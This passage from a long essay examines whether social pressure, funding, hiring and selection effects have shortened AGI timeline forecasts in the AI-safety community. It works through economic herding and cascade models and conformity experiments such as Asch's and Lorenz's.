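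Hiring through friends narrows the range of views further. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for his new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew, because he had to check a stranger from scratch. This is sensible for a small team in a hurry, but it also means that a person who avoids the parties because she dislikes the talk about 2028 is less likely to get the job, though no one has rejected her for her timeline. Applicants from the training programmes have already gone through another selection process. The best-known programme, MATS, is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, and much of its money comes from a small circle of donors linked to effective altruism.

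People who believe in short timelines can also end up hearing less criticism of that belief. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the Alignment Research Center, described how someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might feel that there is no time to write papers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a safety non-profit, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish. Researchers who skip peer review for this reason hear less from academics outside their circle, who are among the people most likely to tell them that the rush is unnecessary.

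Critics say money has already concentrated the field's attention on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network is doing by examining its internal parts. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed the surge of interest in it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Two academics who study language models remarked that students needed advisers, funders needed people to fund, and there was free pizza. If funders can make a topic fashionable, they could presumably do the same for a predicted date for advanced AI. But the Transformer article quotes nobody who lost a grant, a job or a friend over a forecast, and it reports that people generally handle the conflicts of interest in good faith.

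Grants can discourage long timelines even when the funder is fair. Forethought judges that outreach to school and university students, support for politicians early in their careers, and efforts to build up AI safety in China are all worth much less if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027 than if this happens in 2035 or 2045. A funder who expects full automation by the end of 2027 should therefore turn down most such proposals, including good ones. Applicants will notice which proposals succeed. Some will change their projects, and others will write as if they expected AGI sooner than they do. Career advice can have a similar effect, since an adviser who expects AGI in five years will not recommend a six-year PhD.

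Norms about who can speak for effective altruism may also have changed. In a 2025 forum debate, one commenter recalled that ten years earlier, someone who gave AGI little thought because global poverty seemed more important could still lead a university group, work for one of the movement's central organisations or represent it in public. The commenter thought this was no longer true, and that some people were now quite mean to dissenters. Another participant replied that the change was not only social, because most experts had earlier seemed to think that powerful AI was far off, which made it reasonable to spend little time on it. This participant thought that putting global poverty first was still reasonable but now needed "a good bit more reasoning".

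That reply concedes part of the complaint, because the sceptic now has more explaining to do than the believer. But a change in the evidence alone could have the same effect. A doctor who ignores a new drug needs a better reason after the trials than before them. Stronger evidence of social pressure would be people demanding detailed reasons from a colleague who expected AGI in 2045 but not from one who expected it in 2029. The commenter did not describe such a case, and also complained that people were far too polite about the movement's beliefs on AGI. Being able to say this publicly is some evidence against the claim that the community punishes dissent.

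### Talking about early AGI without expecting it

Much of what looks like conformity may come from people focusing on early AGI because they have more leverage there. In 2019, a participant in the argument over Taylor's essay observed that a planner who thinks an urgent problem and a distant one are both possible will put most of her effort into the urgent one.

Suppose a researcher gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and thinks her work would do three times as much good in that case as it would if AGI came later. Multiplying each probability by the relative value of her work gives 0.6 for early arrival (0.2 × 3) and 0.8 for late arrival (0.8 × 1). If extra effort on either case has diminishing returns, she might divide her time in proportion to these numbers and spend about 43% of it (0.6/1.4) on early arrival. Someone who took that share as her forecast would think she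 considers early AGI more than twice as likely as she does.

On the assumptions so far, she still spends most of her time on the late case. The odds against early arrival are four to one, so without diminishing returns she would spend all of it there unless her leverage in the early case were more than four times as high. But her early work might also be useful later. If it keeps half its value when AGI comes late, while work designed for a late arrival is worthless when AGI comes early, an hour of early work is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0. An hour of late work is worth only 0.8. She could then reasonably spend her whole career preparing for early AGI, even though she thinks it has only a 20% chance of happening.

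One respondent to Ord's *Broad Timelines* argued that most people should focus on short timelines because work on them has more leverage. The respondent reasoned that early AGI is riskier, that fewer people are preparing for it, and that it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles the present one. Work aimed at early AGI would also transfer well to later dates, while work aimed at later AGI would transfer less well to earlier ones. But the respondent also gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, so the emphasis on short timelines was not concealing a long one. Someone can accept the leverage argument and also believe in early AGI, in which case the argument does not help explain where the belief came from.

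Forethought doubts that early scenarios have the most leverage in general. In a January 2026 note that it calls rough, it distinguishes two ways of doing good. The value of reducing the risk of an AI takeover is the reduction multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover. The value of improving that future is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover. Longer timelines raise that chance and give people more time to build up money, staff and understanding. The effective-altruism community has grown by 10 to 25% a year, and at that pace its resources would grow two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035.

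Forethought estimates that a future without a takeover is worth 30 to 50% more if AI research is fully automated by 2035 than if it is by 2027, mainly because a very early and rapid change is more likely to leave a few people with extreme power. To have three times the leverage in the 2027 case, the researcher in the example would have to reduce takeover risk by roughly four times as much as she could in the 2035 case. People who know the field well and can start at once may have more leverage on the earlier date, though Forethought does not claim three times as much. Funders would do better to aim at the later part of a two-to-ten-year range, since it is hard to spend billions of dollars well in a hurry. People trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover probably have the most leverage if AGI is more than ten years away.

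These differences can help test the benign explanation. If people dwell on early AGI because of leverage, experienced technical researchers should dwell on it most, funders less, and people working on the concentration of power least. If all three groups talk about 2028 instead, something else is probably contributing, such as pressure or a sincere belief that AGI will arrive then.

Observers disagree about how much AI-safety work assumes short timelines. Ord sees many more pleas for work on very short timelines than on long ones. He suspects that the community may have gone beyond hedging against early AGI to betting on it, although he admits that nobody can easily see the whole portfolio of work. He thinks people undervalue slow projects. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that there is a 20% chance transformative AI will come first, so writing one keeps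 80% of the value it would otherwise have. But a commenter under his essay had seen almost no research reports, outside technical alignment, on how to solve the problem in time if AGI came soon. If that is right, many people who talk about early AGI still choose work that assumes it will take longer.

Emphasis may also change belief over time. The foundation-model sceptic at the Bay Area conference noticed that nearly everyone said there was a 10 or 20% chance that AGI would need a completely different approach. In conversation they mostly forgot this possibility and reasoned from their gut belief, and he admitted doing the same. The researcher who spends 43% of her time on early AGI could likewise keep saying "20%" when asked but make every other decision as if the figure were much higher.

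*AI 2027* prompted an argument about whether its authors were predicting an early date or only emphasising it. A sympathetic LessWrong commenter guessed that they gave 2027 perhaps a 10% chance and had written about it because the public thought it far less likely. Kokotajlo replied that he had thought the timeline was that short. According to one of his co-authors, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they began. When it moved to 2028, they kept the earlier year because changing a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work, and they added a footnote on the front page saying that their medians were somewhat later.

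By mid-2025 he had publicly lengthened his timeline by about a year. He wrote that it was nice, psychologically, to see it lengthening again after several years of shortening. This was a small departure from the short-timelines view, since his median was still the end of 2028. But he had become famous for an early date, and admitting that it was too early does not seem to have harmed him.

Another commenter in that discussion agreed that coverage leaned towards very short timelines, but defended this because a sensible government would have to act on those scenarios first. A critic replied that people share stories about 2027 because they are exciting, not for that reason, and that it would be a coincidence if excitement favoured early scenarios by just the amount that the need to act first justifies. The critic wanted people to correct for the excitement and then decide how much extra attention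 early AGI deserves. This seems right, and it applies to the forums too, where a frightening post has an advantage over one arguing that not much will happen before 2040.

### The fear of sounding like a crank

One defender of short timelines wrote on LessWrong that there was "definitely" an effect pushing the community towards shorter timelines, but also one pushing the rest of the world towards longer ones. In the commenter's view, most people distrust weird ideas, do not want to sound like crackpots and like to appear soberly sceptical. The commenter suspected that these biases were stronger overall than the community's, and recommended judging the technical arguments directly instead of guessing how much to correct for each bias.

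Another participant extended the point to funders, arguing that they tend to be capable generalists who are comfortable with economic arguments and may therefore react too little to detailed technical reasons for expecting AGI soon. If so, an applicant with a very short timeline might face as much resistance from a funder as one with a very long timeline. This contradicts the claim that funders reward urgency, and neither side cited any grant decisions as evidence.

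The two biases mostly affect different people, so they do not cancel out. An economist at an ordinary university may hesitate to give a date as early as 2030 in front of her colleagues, while a researcher in a Berkeley group house may hesitate to give one as late as 2060. People who joined the AI-safety community before ChatGPT presumably minded seeming odd less than most people do, so the wider stigma would restrain them less. Pressure from their friends is unlikely to balance that stigma exactly.

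Todd found that forecasters outside these communities also shortened their timelines, though they weren't under the same social pressure to do so. The wider stigma makes this finding more significant, because some of them had reason to fear looking foolish.

### Were the critics of Mechanize angry about a forecast?

In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, an automation start-up, and people on the Effective Altruism Forum reacted angrily. Erdil is one of the best-known people with long AI timelines, so the anger might at first look like punishment for holding that view, something the other reports don't describe.

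Critics complained that the company would bring AGI closer. The person who started the discussion thought it bad that people from a "safety-focused" organisation were forming a company that would speed up AI, and worried about whether it would use Epoch's benchmarks. Others asked whether donors who had paid for safety research deserved their money back. One commenter suggested that people were upset because they had wrongly thought of Epoch as part of the community, disliked its having received money from Open Philanthropy, opposed any progress in AI's abilities, or accepted the standard arguments about AI risk. The same commenter said the founders believed AI would matter enormously within a few decades, and nobody in the discussion attacked them for expecting it to take that long.

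Commenters also criticised Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, who was not leaving. He had written that he supported faster AI development partly because his older relatives might benefit if explosive growth came in 10 years instead of 20. He said he would not accept a 100-year delay even if it cut the risk that AI would be bad for the world from 15% to 1%. One commenter accused him of selfishness and later withdrew the comment. Others were disappointed that he put his own family ahead of strangers. A defender replied that nobody would have minded his loving his family if he had been more worried about AI. This was probably true, and it suggests that his critics were objecting to how relaxed he was about risk.

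The case is poor evidence of a taboo on long timelines and much better evidence that effective altruists will turn against people who speed up AI. A founder who started the same company but expected full automation by 2028 would hardly have been received more warmly, since her critics would have had less time to prepare for what she was building. Some participants also defended the founders, including one who disclosed an investment in the company and another who thought people were treating an ordinary start-up as if it were likely to change when AGI arrives.

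The row could still affect the community's timelines indirectly. Some participants discussed whether safety organisations should hire people who share their values, or question candidates more closely about their views. People who doubt that AI is very dangerous may also tend to expect it later, as Erdil does, so an employer who screened them out would lose some people with longer timelines. Another commenter wrote that either the movement has less of an orthodoxy about AI than people suppose, or those who disagree with it "are no longer EAs". If people like Erdil leave after such quarrels, the remaining members will have shorter timelines on average, even though nobody objected to anyone's timelines.

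## Models of how social pressure could bend forecasts

A community can come to expect AGI soon even if nobody in it disapproves of longer forecasts. Economists have built models of how such agreement forms since about 1990, mostly to explain the behavior of investors and professional forecasters, and several of these models apply well to AI timelines. The models differ in whether people copy one another sensibly, misjudge how much evidence they have, say things they don't believe, or join groups that already agree with them.

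### Copying that makes sense

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo take turns saying whether AGI timelines are "short" (within ten years) or "long" (later). Each starts out thinking the two answers equally likely, and each has studied private evidence that points to the right answer 60% of the time. Anyone who ends up undecided flips a coin.

Ana's evidence points to short, so she says "short". Ben can infer her evidence from her answer. If his own also points to short, he says "short" too. If it points to long, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he flips a coin. Suppose Ben says "short" and Cleo's evidence points to long. If AGI is near, the chance that Ana and Ben both say "short" is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. The 0.8 is Ben's 60% chance of having evidence for short, plus half of his 40% chance of having evidence for long. If AGI is far off, the chance is 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%. Cleo multiplies the 48%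 by 0.4 and the 28% by 0.6 to account for her own evidence, which gives 0.192 and 0.168. She therefore gives short a probability of 53% and says "short" despite her own evidence.

Dan speaks next and knows that Cleo would have said "short" whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her. He is therefore in the same position she was in, and he also says "short", as does everyone after him. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) named this an informational cascade. By the time ten people have spoken, the chance that a cascade has begun is over 99.9%.

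About 37% of these cascades settle on the wrong answer. The first two speakers agree on the right answer 48% of the time and on the wrong one 28% of the time. Otherwise they disagree, their answers cancel out, and the next two people start afresh, so the share of wrong cascades is 28/(48 + 28). One person relying on her own evidence would be wrong 40% of the time, so a crowd of thousands does hardly better. If 101 people instead pooled their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong about 2% of the time.

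Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, illustrates the same problem with 100 diners choosing between two restaurants. Everyone starts out thinking that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine diners have private tips that favour B, but the one whose tip favours A chooses first. The second diner's tip cancels out the first, so she falls back on A's initial advantage, and everyone follows her into what is almost certainly the worse restaurant. If she had trusted her own tip, the third diner and all the rest would have chosen B. A group may therefore do better if its first few members can't see one another's choices. Ord's 2017 exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute worked this way.

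A respected forecaster can start a cascade on her own. If Ana's evidence is right 65% of the time and everyone else's 60%, Ben gives her answer a 55% chance of being right even when his own evidence contradicts it. He therefore copies her, as does everyone after him, and the community's forecasts reflect only Ana's evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that everyone from Cleo onwards would be better off if Ana were slightly less well informed than the others, because Ben would then rely on his own evidence. In a small field, a widely admired report published before any others could have the same effect.

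But cascades break easily. Suppose that before Cleo speaks, someone publishes a test result that points to long and is right only 58% of the time, making it weaker evidence than her own. It would lower her probability of short from 53% to 45%, and she would say "long". The result would have the same effect if it were published just before the thousandth speaker, because only Ana's and Ben's calls contained any information. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this fragility with conformity that people enforce by punishing deviants, which becomes more robust the longer it lasts. They also calculated how much public information helps when private evidence is right 75% of the time. With none, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public disclosure per thousand people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

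AI companies publish new models and test results all the time, so a mistaken consensus that rested on two early opinions should have broken by now. This makes it hard to explain several years of short timelines as a pure cascade. The best reply is that these results show what AI can do today, and they won't break a cascade if people can fit them to very different dates. Karpathy, for example, was impressed by coding agents and still expected AGI to take ten years.

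### Do probabilities help?

Cleo's cascade depends on the fact that she must give a one-word answer. She says "short" whatever her evidence, but her confidence in that answer is 53% if her evidence points to long and 72% if it points to short. If she stated the number, Dan could tell which evidence she had, and the cascade would never start. Bikhchandani and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people generally converge on the right answer when they can choose from a continuous range. Critics made the same objection to herding models of financial crises, and *Financial Crises as Herds* (Chari and Kehoe, 2003) tries to rebut it for investors. The objection is stronger for timelines, since any forecaster can give a date or a percentage. The loose labels "short" and "long" are therefore riskier than they look, because they leave out the detail that would reveal what the speaker knows.

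One writer on the Alignment Forum worried about the opposite. The writer, whose median for AGI was around 2075, felt uneasy about giving probabilities at all, because they seemed to feed information cascades and to hide the reasoning that would be more useful to others. (The writer gave some anyway, and made fun of them.)

Both views can be right, because stating a probability protects a group from cascades only if listeners can tell how much of it reflects the speaker's own evidence. Dan can work backwards from Cleo's 53% only because he knows whom she had heard and how good her evidence was. If a stranger at a party says "53%", listeners can't tell whether it comes from a month of study or from what three other guests said in the kitchen.

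### Counting the same opinion many times

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke (2022) complained on the Effective Altruism Forum that people usually can't tell whether a reported timeline is someone's own. He suspected that only a few of the many people reporting timelines in the community had worked out their own, while the rest deferred to someone else's forecast and seldom said so. He feared that everyone was treating everyone else's view as independent when all of it came from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

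Counting repeated opinions as independent evidence can make a forecaster much too confident. Suppose two researchers have studied the question independently, and each one's opinion favours short timelines by 1.5 to 1. Someone who starts at even odds should multiply the two and get 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. If she instead hears "short" only from ten friends who are all repeating the two researchers, she should still be at 69%. But if she treats the friends as ten independent sources, she raises 1.5 to the tenth power, gets odds of about 58 to 1, and becomes 98% sure.

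The friends may also have done a little thinking of their own. If each friend's thinking was worth odds of 1.1 to 1, the right answer would be 85%. She can't know whether to be at 69% or 85% without asking each of them how they reached their view, which is what Clarke wanted people to do. He also wanted forecasters to volunteer this information. One of his model answers was "I don't have independent views and I honestly don't know who to defer to".

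Double counting is a different mistake from Cleo's. In a cascade, everyone reasons correctly and knows that the hundredth person to say "short" adds no information, so nobody becomes very confident. People who double count grow more confident with every voice they hear, and they will be hard to persuade later. A community of them would come to believe it had the question "pretty worked out", as Clarke put it. He also expected groups who talk mostly to one another to converge on similar dates for no good reason, though he thought this might sometimes be useful because somebody should be doing serious work on each assumption.

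A commenter on Clarke's post had seen such a chain. In 2018 more than a dozen people told the commenter that AI was about to reach a certain threshold. When asked why, they said that many smart people they trusted thought so. The commenter then asked a couple of these smart people, who said that other smart people were saying it and that it had come from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. The commenter no longer remembered the threshold, but AI reached it about a year later. Double counting Hassabis's opinion would have made a listener too confident in it, even though it turned out to be right.

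Asking for reasons doesn't always solve the problem. Another commenter argued that someone who hears "AI is N years away because of X, Y and Z" may believe she is weighing the reasons when she is just trusting the speaker. Accepting an argument because it persuades you isn't deference by the forum's usual definition, but the selection of arguments you hear can still bias your forecast. If someone's friends pass on only the arguments for short timelines that impressed them, she could judge every one correctly and still end up with a date that is too early.

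A third commenter described the reverse habit, "anti-deference". Readers who have decided that Gary Marcus is always wrong might expect AGI sooner after hearing him say it is far away. This would be reasonable only if he were wrong more often than chance. If he knew nothing about the subject, his view would give them no reason to change their forecast.

### Shading a forecast to fit in

Cleo and the overconfident listener both say what they think, but other models describe people who don't. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed that managers may ignore their own information and imitate other managers' investments because they care about their reputations. The diners in Banerjee's restaurant example choose for themselves and want only to choose well, whereas these managers invest other people's money and want to look clever.

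In their model, each of two managers is either smart or dumb, and neither knows which. Smart managers receive useful information and dumb ones receive noise. The managers invest one after the other, and the job market later judges them on what they chose and how it turned out. Smart managers tend to receive the same information, so if the two choose differently, the market suspects that at least one is dumb. The second manager can avoid this by copying the first. If the investment then fails, the second manager's reputation suffers less than if he had failed alone, because the first made the same mistake.

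Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers can herd even if smart managers don't see the same things. Once the second manager thinks the first is probably right, she also thinks copying him will probably make her look smart. Scharfstein and Stein missed this because they worked with a special case in which the two considerations exactly balance.

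An AI forecaster may feel even more pressure to agree than these managers do. People eventually find out whether an investment made money, but nobody can yet tell whether a forecast of 2045 is right. For now, her colleagues can judge her mainly by whether she sounds like the people they already consider well informed.

A simple formula shows how a forecaster might compromise. (It is an illustration and doesn't come from Scharfstein and Stein.) Let *m* be her private median, 15 years from now, and *c* the median her group expects to hear, 5 years from now. She reports a number *r* that minimises

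(*r* − *m*)² + λ(*r* − *c*)²

The first term is her discomfort at misstating her view, and the second is the social penalty for standing out. λ is the weight she gives to the social penalty, here 0.5. Setting the derivative to zero gives *r* = (*m* + λ*c*)/(1 + λ), which is 17.5/1.5, or about 11.7 years. The weighted sum of the two terms is about 33 at this compromise, compared with 50 if she reports her true view and 100 if she fully conforms. If she weighted both terms equally, she would say 10 years.

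The economist Timur Kuran called this sort of misstatement preference falsification, and wrote *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) about it. In reputational herding, Scharfstein and Stein's manager fears being wrong on her own, so she would happily disagree with the others if she were certain of being proved right. Someone falsifying her preferences fears disapproval for the opinion itself, and being proved right may not help her. The formula covers both fears, and the most obvious test for either is to let her answer anonymously. The second term then disappears, and she should say 15.

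Pressure of this kind fades unless someone maintains it. Suppose everyone in a group privately has a median forecast of 15 years to AGI and wrongly thinks the others expect to hear 5. They all report 11.7. If they then treat 11.7 as the new norm, they report 13.9 in the next round and 14.6 in the one after. The original norm loses its effect within a few rounds unless some members truly expect AGI in five years or someone with authority keeps repeating that figure.

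Ottaviani and Sørensen compare their work with a 1993 model by Canice Prendergast of "yes-men", employees who stay too close to what they think the boss believes. A lab's chief executive could be such a boss. A norm could also survive because newcomers believe it. If recruits hear 11.7 and take it for the group's honest opinion, some will come to believe a figure that others first gave out of tact.

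### When it pays to stand out

Reputation can lead forecasters to shade their forecasts toward the consensus or to exaggerate their disagreement with it. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, worked out when each would happen. Suppose the shared starting estimate is 5 years, and a forecaster's own evidence, which is equally reliable, points to 25. Her honest forecast is 15, halfway between them.

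Suppose a forecaster's evidence points to 25, but she expects the truth to be about 15. If she reports 15, an audience that takes her at her word can work out that her evidence pointed to 25. They will later judge her talent by how close that evidence came to the truth, so she would rather they thought it had pointed to 15. An honest forecaster with evidence for 15 would report 10, so she reports 10.

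This trick works only on a naive audience. An audience that knows what forecasters are doing will correct for it, and Ottaviani and Sørensen show that no forecaster can then convey everything she knows. In the one equilibrium they work out in detail, she can credibly say only whether her evidence is above or below the starting point. Applied to timelines, this would mean that an audience could learn from a forecast only whether the forecaster's evidence pointed to shorter or longer timelines than usual.

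Forecasters exaggerate when only the winner gets the credit. Honest forecasts bunch around the consensus, so a forecaster who is right near it must share the credit with many others. Moving a little further out hardly lowers her chance of being right, and she has fewer rivals if she is. With very many contestants, a forecaster whose honest forecast is 15 would say about 17.4. Forecasters who know they are good may also exaggerate, because well-informed people stray further from the consensus on average, so a bold forecast makes them look well informed.

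*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) covers reputation, contests and bias in a single framework, with bias meaning that forecasters want their audience to do something. An executive raising money and a campaigner seeking regulation could both have this bias, and both might prefer to forecast an early date.

Whether someone forecasting AI timelines is herding or exaggerating depends on which group she has in mind. Suppose she lives in Berkeley and publicly predicts AGI in three years when she privately expects it in six. She is herding if she is thinking of her housemates, who all say two years, and exaggerating if she is thinking of the general public, who say 30. The same forecast would bring her fame and help her get along with her housemates, so we can't tell from the forecast alone which she wanted.

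With enough resolved forecasts, we could tell herding from exaggeration by checking how people's errors relate to their forecasts. If a forecaster who herds predicts a later date than the consensus, the event tends to happen even later, because she moved less far from the consensus than her evidence justified. If she exaggerates instead, the event tends to happen closer to the consensus date than she predicted. Honest forecasts show neither pattern. AGI will arrive at most once, so this test can work only on smaller predictions, such as benchmark scores.

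Ottaviani and Sørensen also warn against two ways of inferring herding from forecasts. Even honest forecasts usually vary less than outcomes do, because a careful forecaster gives noisy evidence only partial weight, so journalists are wrong to treat low variation as proof of herding, as they often do. A tight cluster of forecasts isn't proof either unless we know how much information the forecasters had. If ten people at one lab all say 2029, they may be afraid to disagree with one another, or they may have seen the same unreleased model.

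### Joining a group that already agrees

Selection can make short timelines more common in a group without anyone copying, miscounting or pretending. Take 1,000 people who might work on AI safety, of whom 200 have short timelines and 800 have long ones. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to join the field, so suppose that 10% of them do, compared with 1% of the others. The field then has 20 members with short timelines and 8 with long ones. The share with short timelines is 71%, up from 20% among the original 1,000, though nobody has changed their mind or felt any pressure.

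Departures can further raise the share of members with short timelines. Suppose a group has 20 members with short timelines and 8 with long ones. If a quarter of the 20 and half of the 8 quit over the next few years, 15 and 4 remain, and the share with short timelines rises from 71% to 79%. People may leave for reasons unrelated to timelines, as the quarrel over Mechanize showed.

The 71% would be the same whether AGI was 5 years away or 50, because it depends only on how many people started with each view and how readily each group joined. A newcomer who treats it as evidence about AGI is therefore making a mistake. The members may still be right, since they may have formed their views by studying the evidence, just as people who join a volcano observatory may expect an eruption because they have studied the volcano.

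### The same models with the opposite result

The same models could equally push forecasts toward long timelines. If Ana's evidence had pointed to long timelines, Ben and Cleo could have started a cascade in that direction by the same steps. Before anyone speaks, the two kinds of cascade are equally likely. A careless listener who heard ten friends repeat two researchers who favour long timelines would become 98% sure that AGI is more than ten years away, and in 2020 the most quotable source in the AI-safety community was Cotra's report, which had a median 30 years in the future. A forecaster with a private median of 15 years would say 20 in a group that expects to hear 30. If a profession attracts 10% of the people with long timelines and 1% of those with short ones, it ends up with 80 people who have long timelines and 2 who have short ones.

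The models show that social pressure could distort sensible people's forecasts, but not whether it has affected AI timelines or made them too short. To learn the direction of any effect, we have to look at who spoke first, whom people defer to, what employers reward and who joins. Fundraising and recruiting incentives at frontier labs push forecasts toward early dates, while the fear of sounding like a crank pushes them toward late ones, and the models don't establish which is stronger.

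A forecast distorted by social pressure can be more accurate than the forecaster's private estimate. For example, a forecaster might privately expect AGI in 15 years but say 11.7 to please her friends. If AGI arrives in eight years, her public forecast is off by 3.7 years and her private one by 7.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

The mechanisms would leave different traces, and so would the innocent explanation that people simply followed the evidence.

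| Mechanism | Named and anonymous forecasts | As more people agree | When new evidence arrives | When someone joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | The same | Confidence stays modest | Even weak public evidence can reverse the consensus | She adopts the group's answer but can name private evidence against it |
| Double counting | The same | Confidence keeps rising | People barely move until they trace their sources | Her confidence grows with the number of people she meets |
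| Shading to fit in | Different, with anonymous ones further from the norm | Stated views bunch together and private ones don't | Private views move first | Her public forecast changes and her private one doesn't |
| Selection | The same | No effect on anyone | Each person updates separately | Nothing changes, because she agreed already |
| Good evidence alone | The same | Confidence rises only if the others know something new | Everyone moves, including outsiders | She changes her mind and can say which facts did it |

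Some of these signs are less reliable than they look. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that in Kuran's 1989 model, even conformity enforced by punishment can collapse after a small shock, so a sudden change of opinion doesn't prove there was a cascade. People who have absorbed a view from their friends may also sincerely offer facts to support it.

The mechanisms can also combine. A newcomer might join the group of 20 people with short timelines and 8 with long ones when 4 of the 8 are keeping quiet to avoid an argument. She would hear 20 people argue for short timelines and 4 for long ones. If she started at even odds and treated each opinion as independent evidence favoring that view by 1.5 to 1, she would end up about 99.8% certain of short timelines. An anonymous survey would reveal the views of the 4 silent members, but she would still be more than 99% certain. To judge how confident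 to be, she would also need to know how many of the 28 had done any work of their own.

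## Experiments and field studies on conformity among forecasters

The best test for social pressure on AI timelines would be to randomly assign forecasters to see either early or late dates from their colleagues, then compare what the forecasters say in public and in private. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The closest evidence comes from studies of people judging the lengths of lines, guessing Swiss crime figures, forecasting company earnings and setting interest rates, and from two projects in which people argued for months about whether AI will destroy humanity.

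### Agreeing with an obvious mistake

The psychologist Solomon Asch put one unsuspecting person in a group of eight who took turns saying aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. Asch (1952) had told the other seven to give the same wrong answer on certain trials, and these errors were much larger than those people made when judging alone. According to FORRT's *Conformity*, a teaching text, the seven gave wrong answers on 12 of 18 trials, and the subjects went along with them 32% of the time. Three quarters of the subjects did so at least once. When the group answered correctly, the subjects were right 99% of the time, so poor eyesight does not explain their errors.

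If a single member of the group gave the right answer, conformity fell to 5%. When Asch let subjects write their answers down while the others spoke, they made about a third as many errors as usual. Although the question was easy, some of those who gave in had misstated their beliefs. They told Asch afterwards that they had known the group was wrong and hadn't wanted to stand out. More of them had changed their beliefs, because they concluded that seven people were unlikely to be mistaken and that the fault must be their own.

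Other researchers have mostly reproduced Asch's conformity effect, though not always at the same strength. Rod Bond and Peter Smith (1996) pooled 133 studies from 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. *The power of social influence*, a Swiss experiment published in 2023, found an error rate of 33%, almost the same as Asch's. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 replication with 76 political science students in Bosnia and Herzegovina, 59% of whom conformed at least once. They conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group, as it usually does for someone on LessWrong or at a lab.

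Asch's subjects were among strangers they would never need to impress again, so his results may understate how much people conform in front of their managers and housemates. But few people at a lab or on a forum face a unanimous majority. A researcher who expects AGI in 2045 can find well-known people who agree with her, so she is more like the subjects who had an ally, who conformed less. She also can't check the date by looking, so moving toward her colleagues' view may be a reasonable inference, whereas Asch's subjects were plainly wrong to move.

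Opinions people already care about are a closer match for AI timelines than judgments about the length of lines. In *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, students discussed a politically charged subject with a group who all disagreed with them and gave reasons. A third of the students changed their opinion because of the new information and the social pressure together. Another 10% responded to the social pressure alone, and 10% to the information alone. The sample was small, but the result suggests that it may be a mistake to ask whether arguments or friends changed someone's timeline, since most of the students who changed their opinion responded to both.

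### Guessing in a queue

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the kind of copying that Bikhchandani and colleagues had described in theory. They used two urns of three balls each. Two balls in urn A had one marking and the third had another, while urn B had the opposite mix. After the experimenters chose an urn at random, each person in turn privately drew a ball, put it back and announced which urn she thought it was. A correct answer earned two dollars. Cascades formed in roughly 70% of the rounds in which earlier answers made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn.

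This shows that people can reason their way into a cascade, but later work found them less willing to copy others than the theory predicts. Georg Weizsäcker (2010) combined the data from 13 such experiments. To maximize their earnings, participants should have contradicted their own evidence whenever it was more likely wrong than right. On average, they did so only when the odds that it was wrong reached about two to one, and they earned less as a result.

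If AI forecasters behave the same way, Cleo, who overrode her own evidence at 53%, defers to others more than most of the community would. Most people in her place would have said "long", which would have given later forecasters useful information. But participants in the urn experiments all had equally good evidence and knew it. A newcomer to AI safety may think that senior people have far better evidence than she does, and then even someone who usually trusts her own evidence would copy them.

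### Seeing everyone else's estimate

AI timelines are numerical estimates, so experiments on numerical guesses are more relevant to them than urn experiments are. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich questions such as how many murders took place in Switzerland in a given year. Each student answered every question five times and was paid for accuracy. Between rounds, some students saw nothing, others saw the average of their group's answers, and others saw every answer. Those who saw other people's answers moved closer together and became more confident, but the group's average did not become noticeably more accurate.

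The psychologist Simon Farrell replied in the same year that social influence had helped the individuals, even if it hadn't helped the crowd. Both findings can hold at once, because of an identity:

(error of the average)² = average of the squared individual errors − variance of the guesses

Suppose three forecasters expect AGI in 5, 15 and 25 years, and it arrives in 12. Their average forecast is 15, which is off by 3. The squared individual errors are 49, 9 and 169, with an average of about 75.7. The variance of the forecasts is about 66.7, which is lower by 9, the square of the average forecast's error. If the forecasters then talk and their forecasts become 12, 15 and 18, the average forecast is still 15 and still off by 3, but the average squared individual error falls to 15 because the variance falls to 6.

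After the conversation, each of the three forecasters is at least as close to the truth as before, but an outsider who knows only their average has gained nothing. If he takes the narrow range of 12 to 18 years as a sign of how much the group knows, he is worse off than when their forecasts were further apart. A community could therefore make most of its members better forecasters and still mislead everyone who relies on its consensus.

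Individuals also improved in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, in which groups of six estimated proportions in a picture. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median person's error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after one round of influence and then only to 9.8. Most of the gain came from the first look at other people's answers, so a forecaster who has already read many timelines may learn little from another. The benefit also depends on the crowd starting out roughly right. According to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, when a crowd starts out biased, influence draws its members toward the wrong value, and their agreement makes that value look correct.

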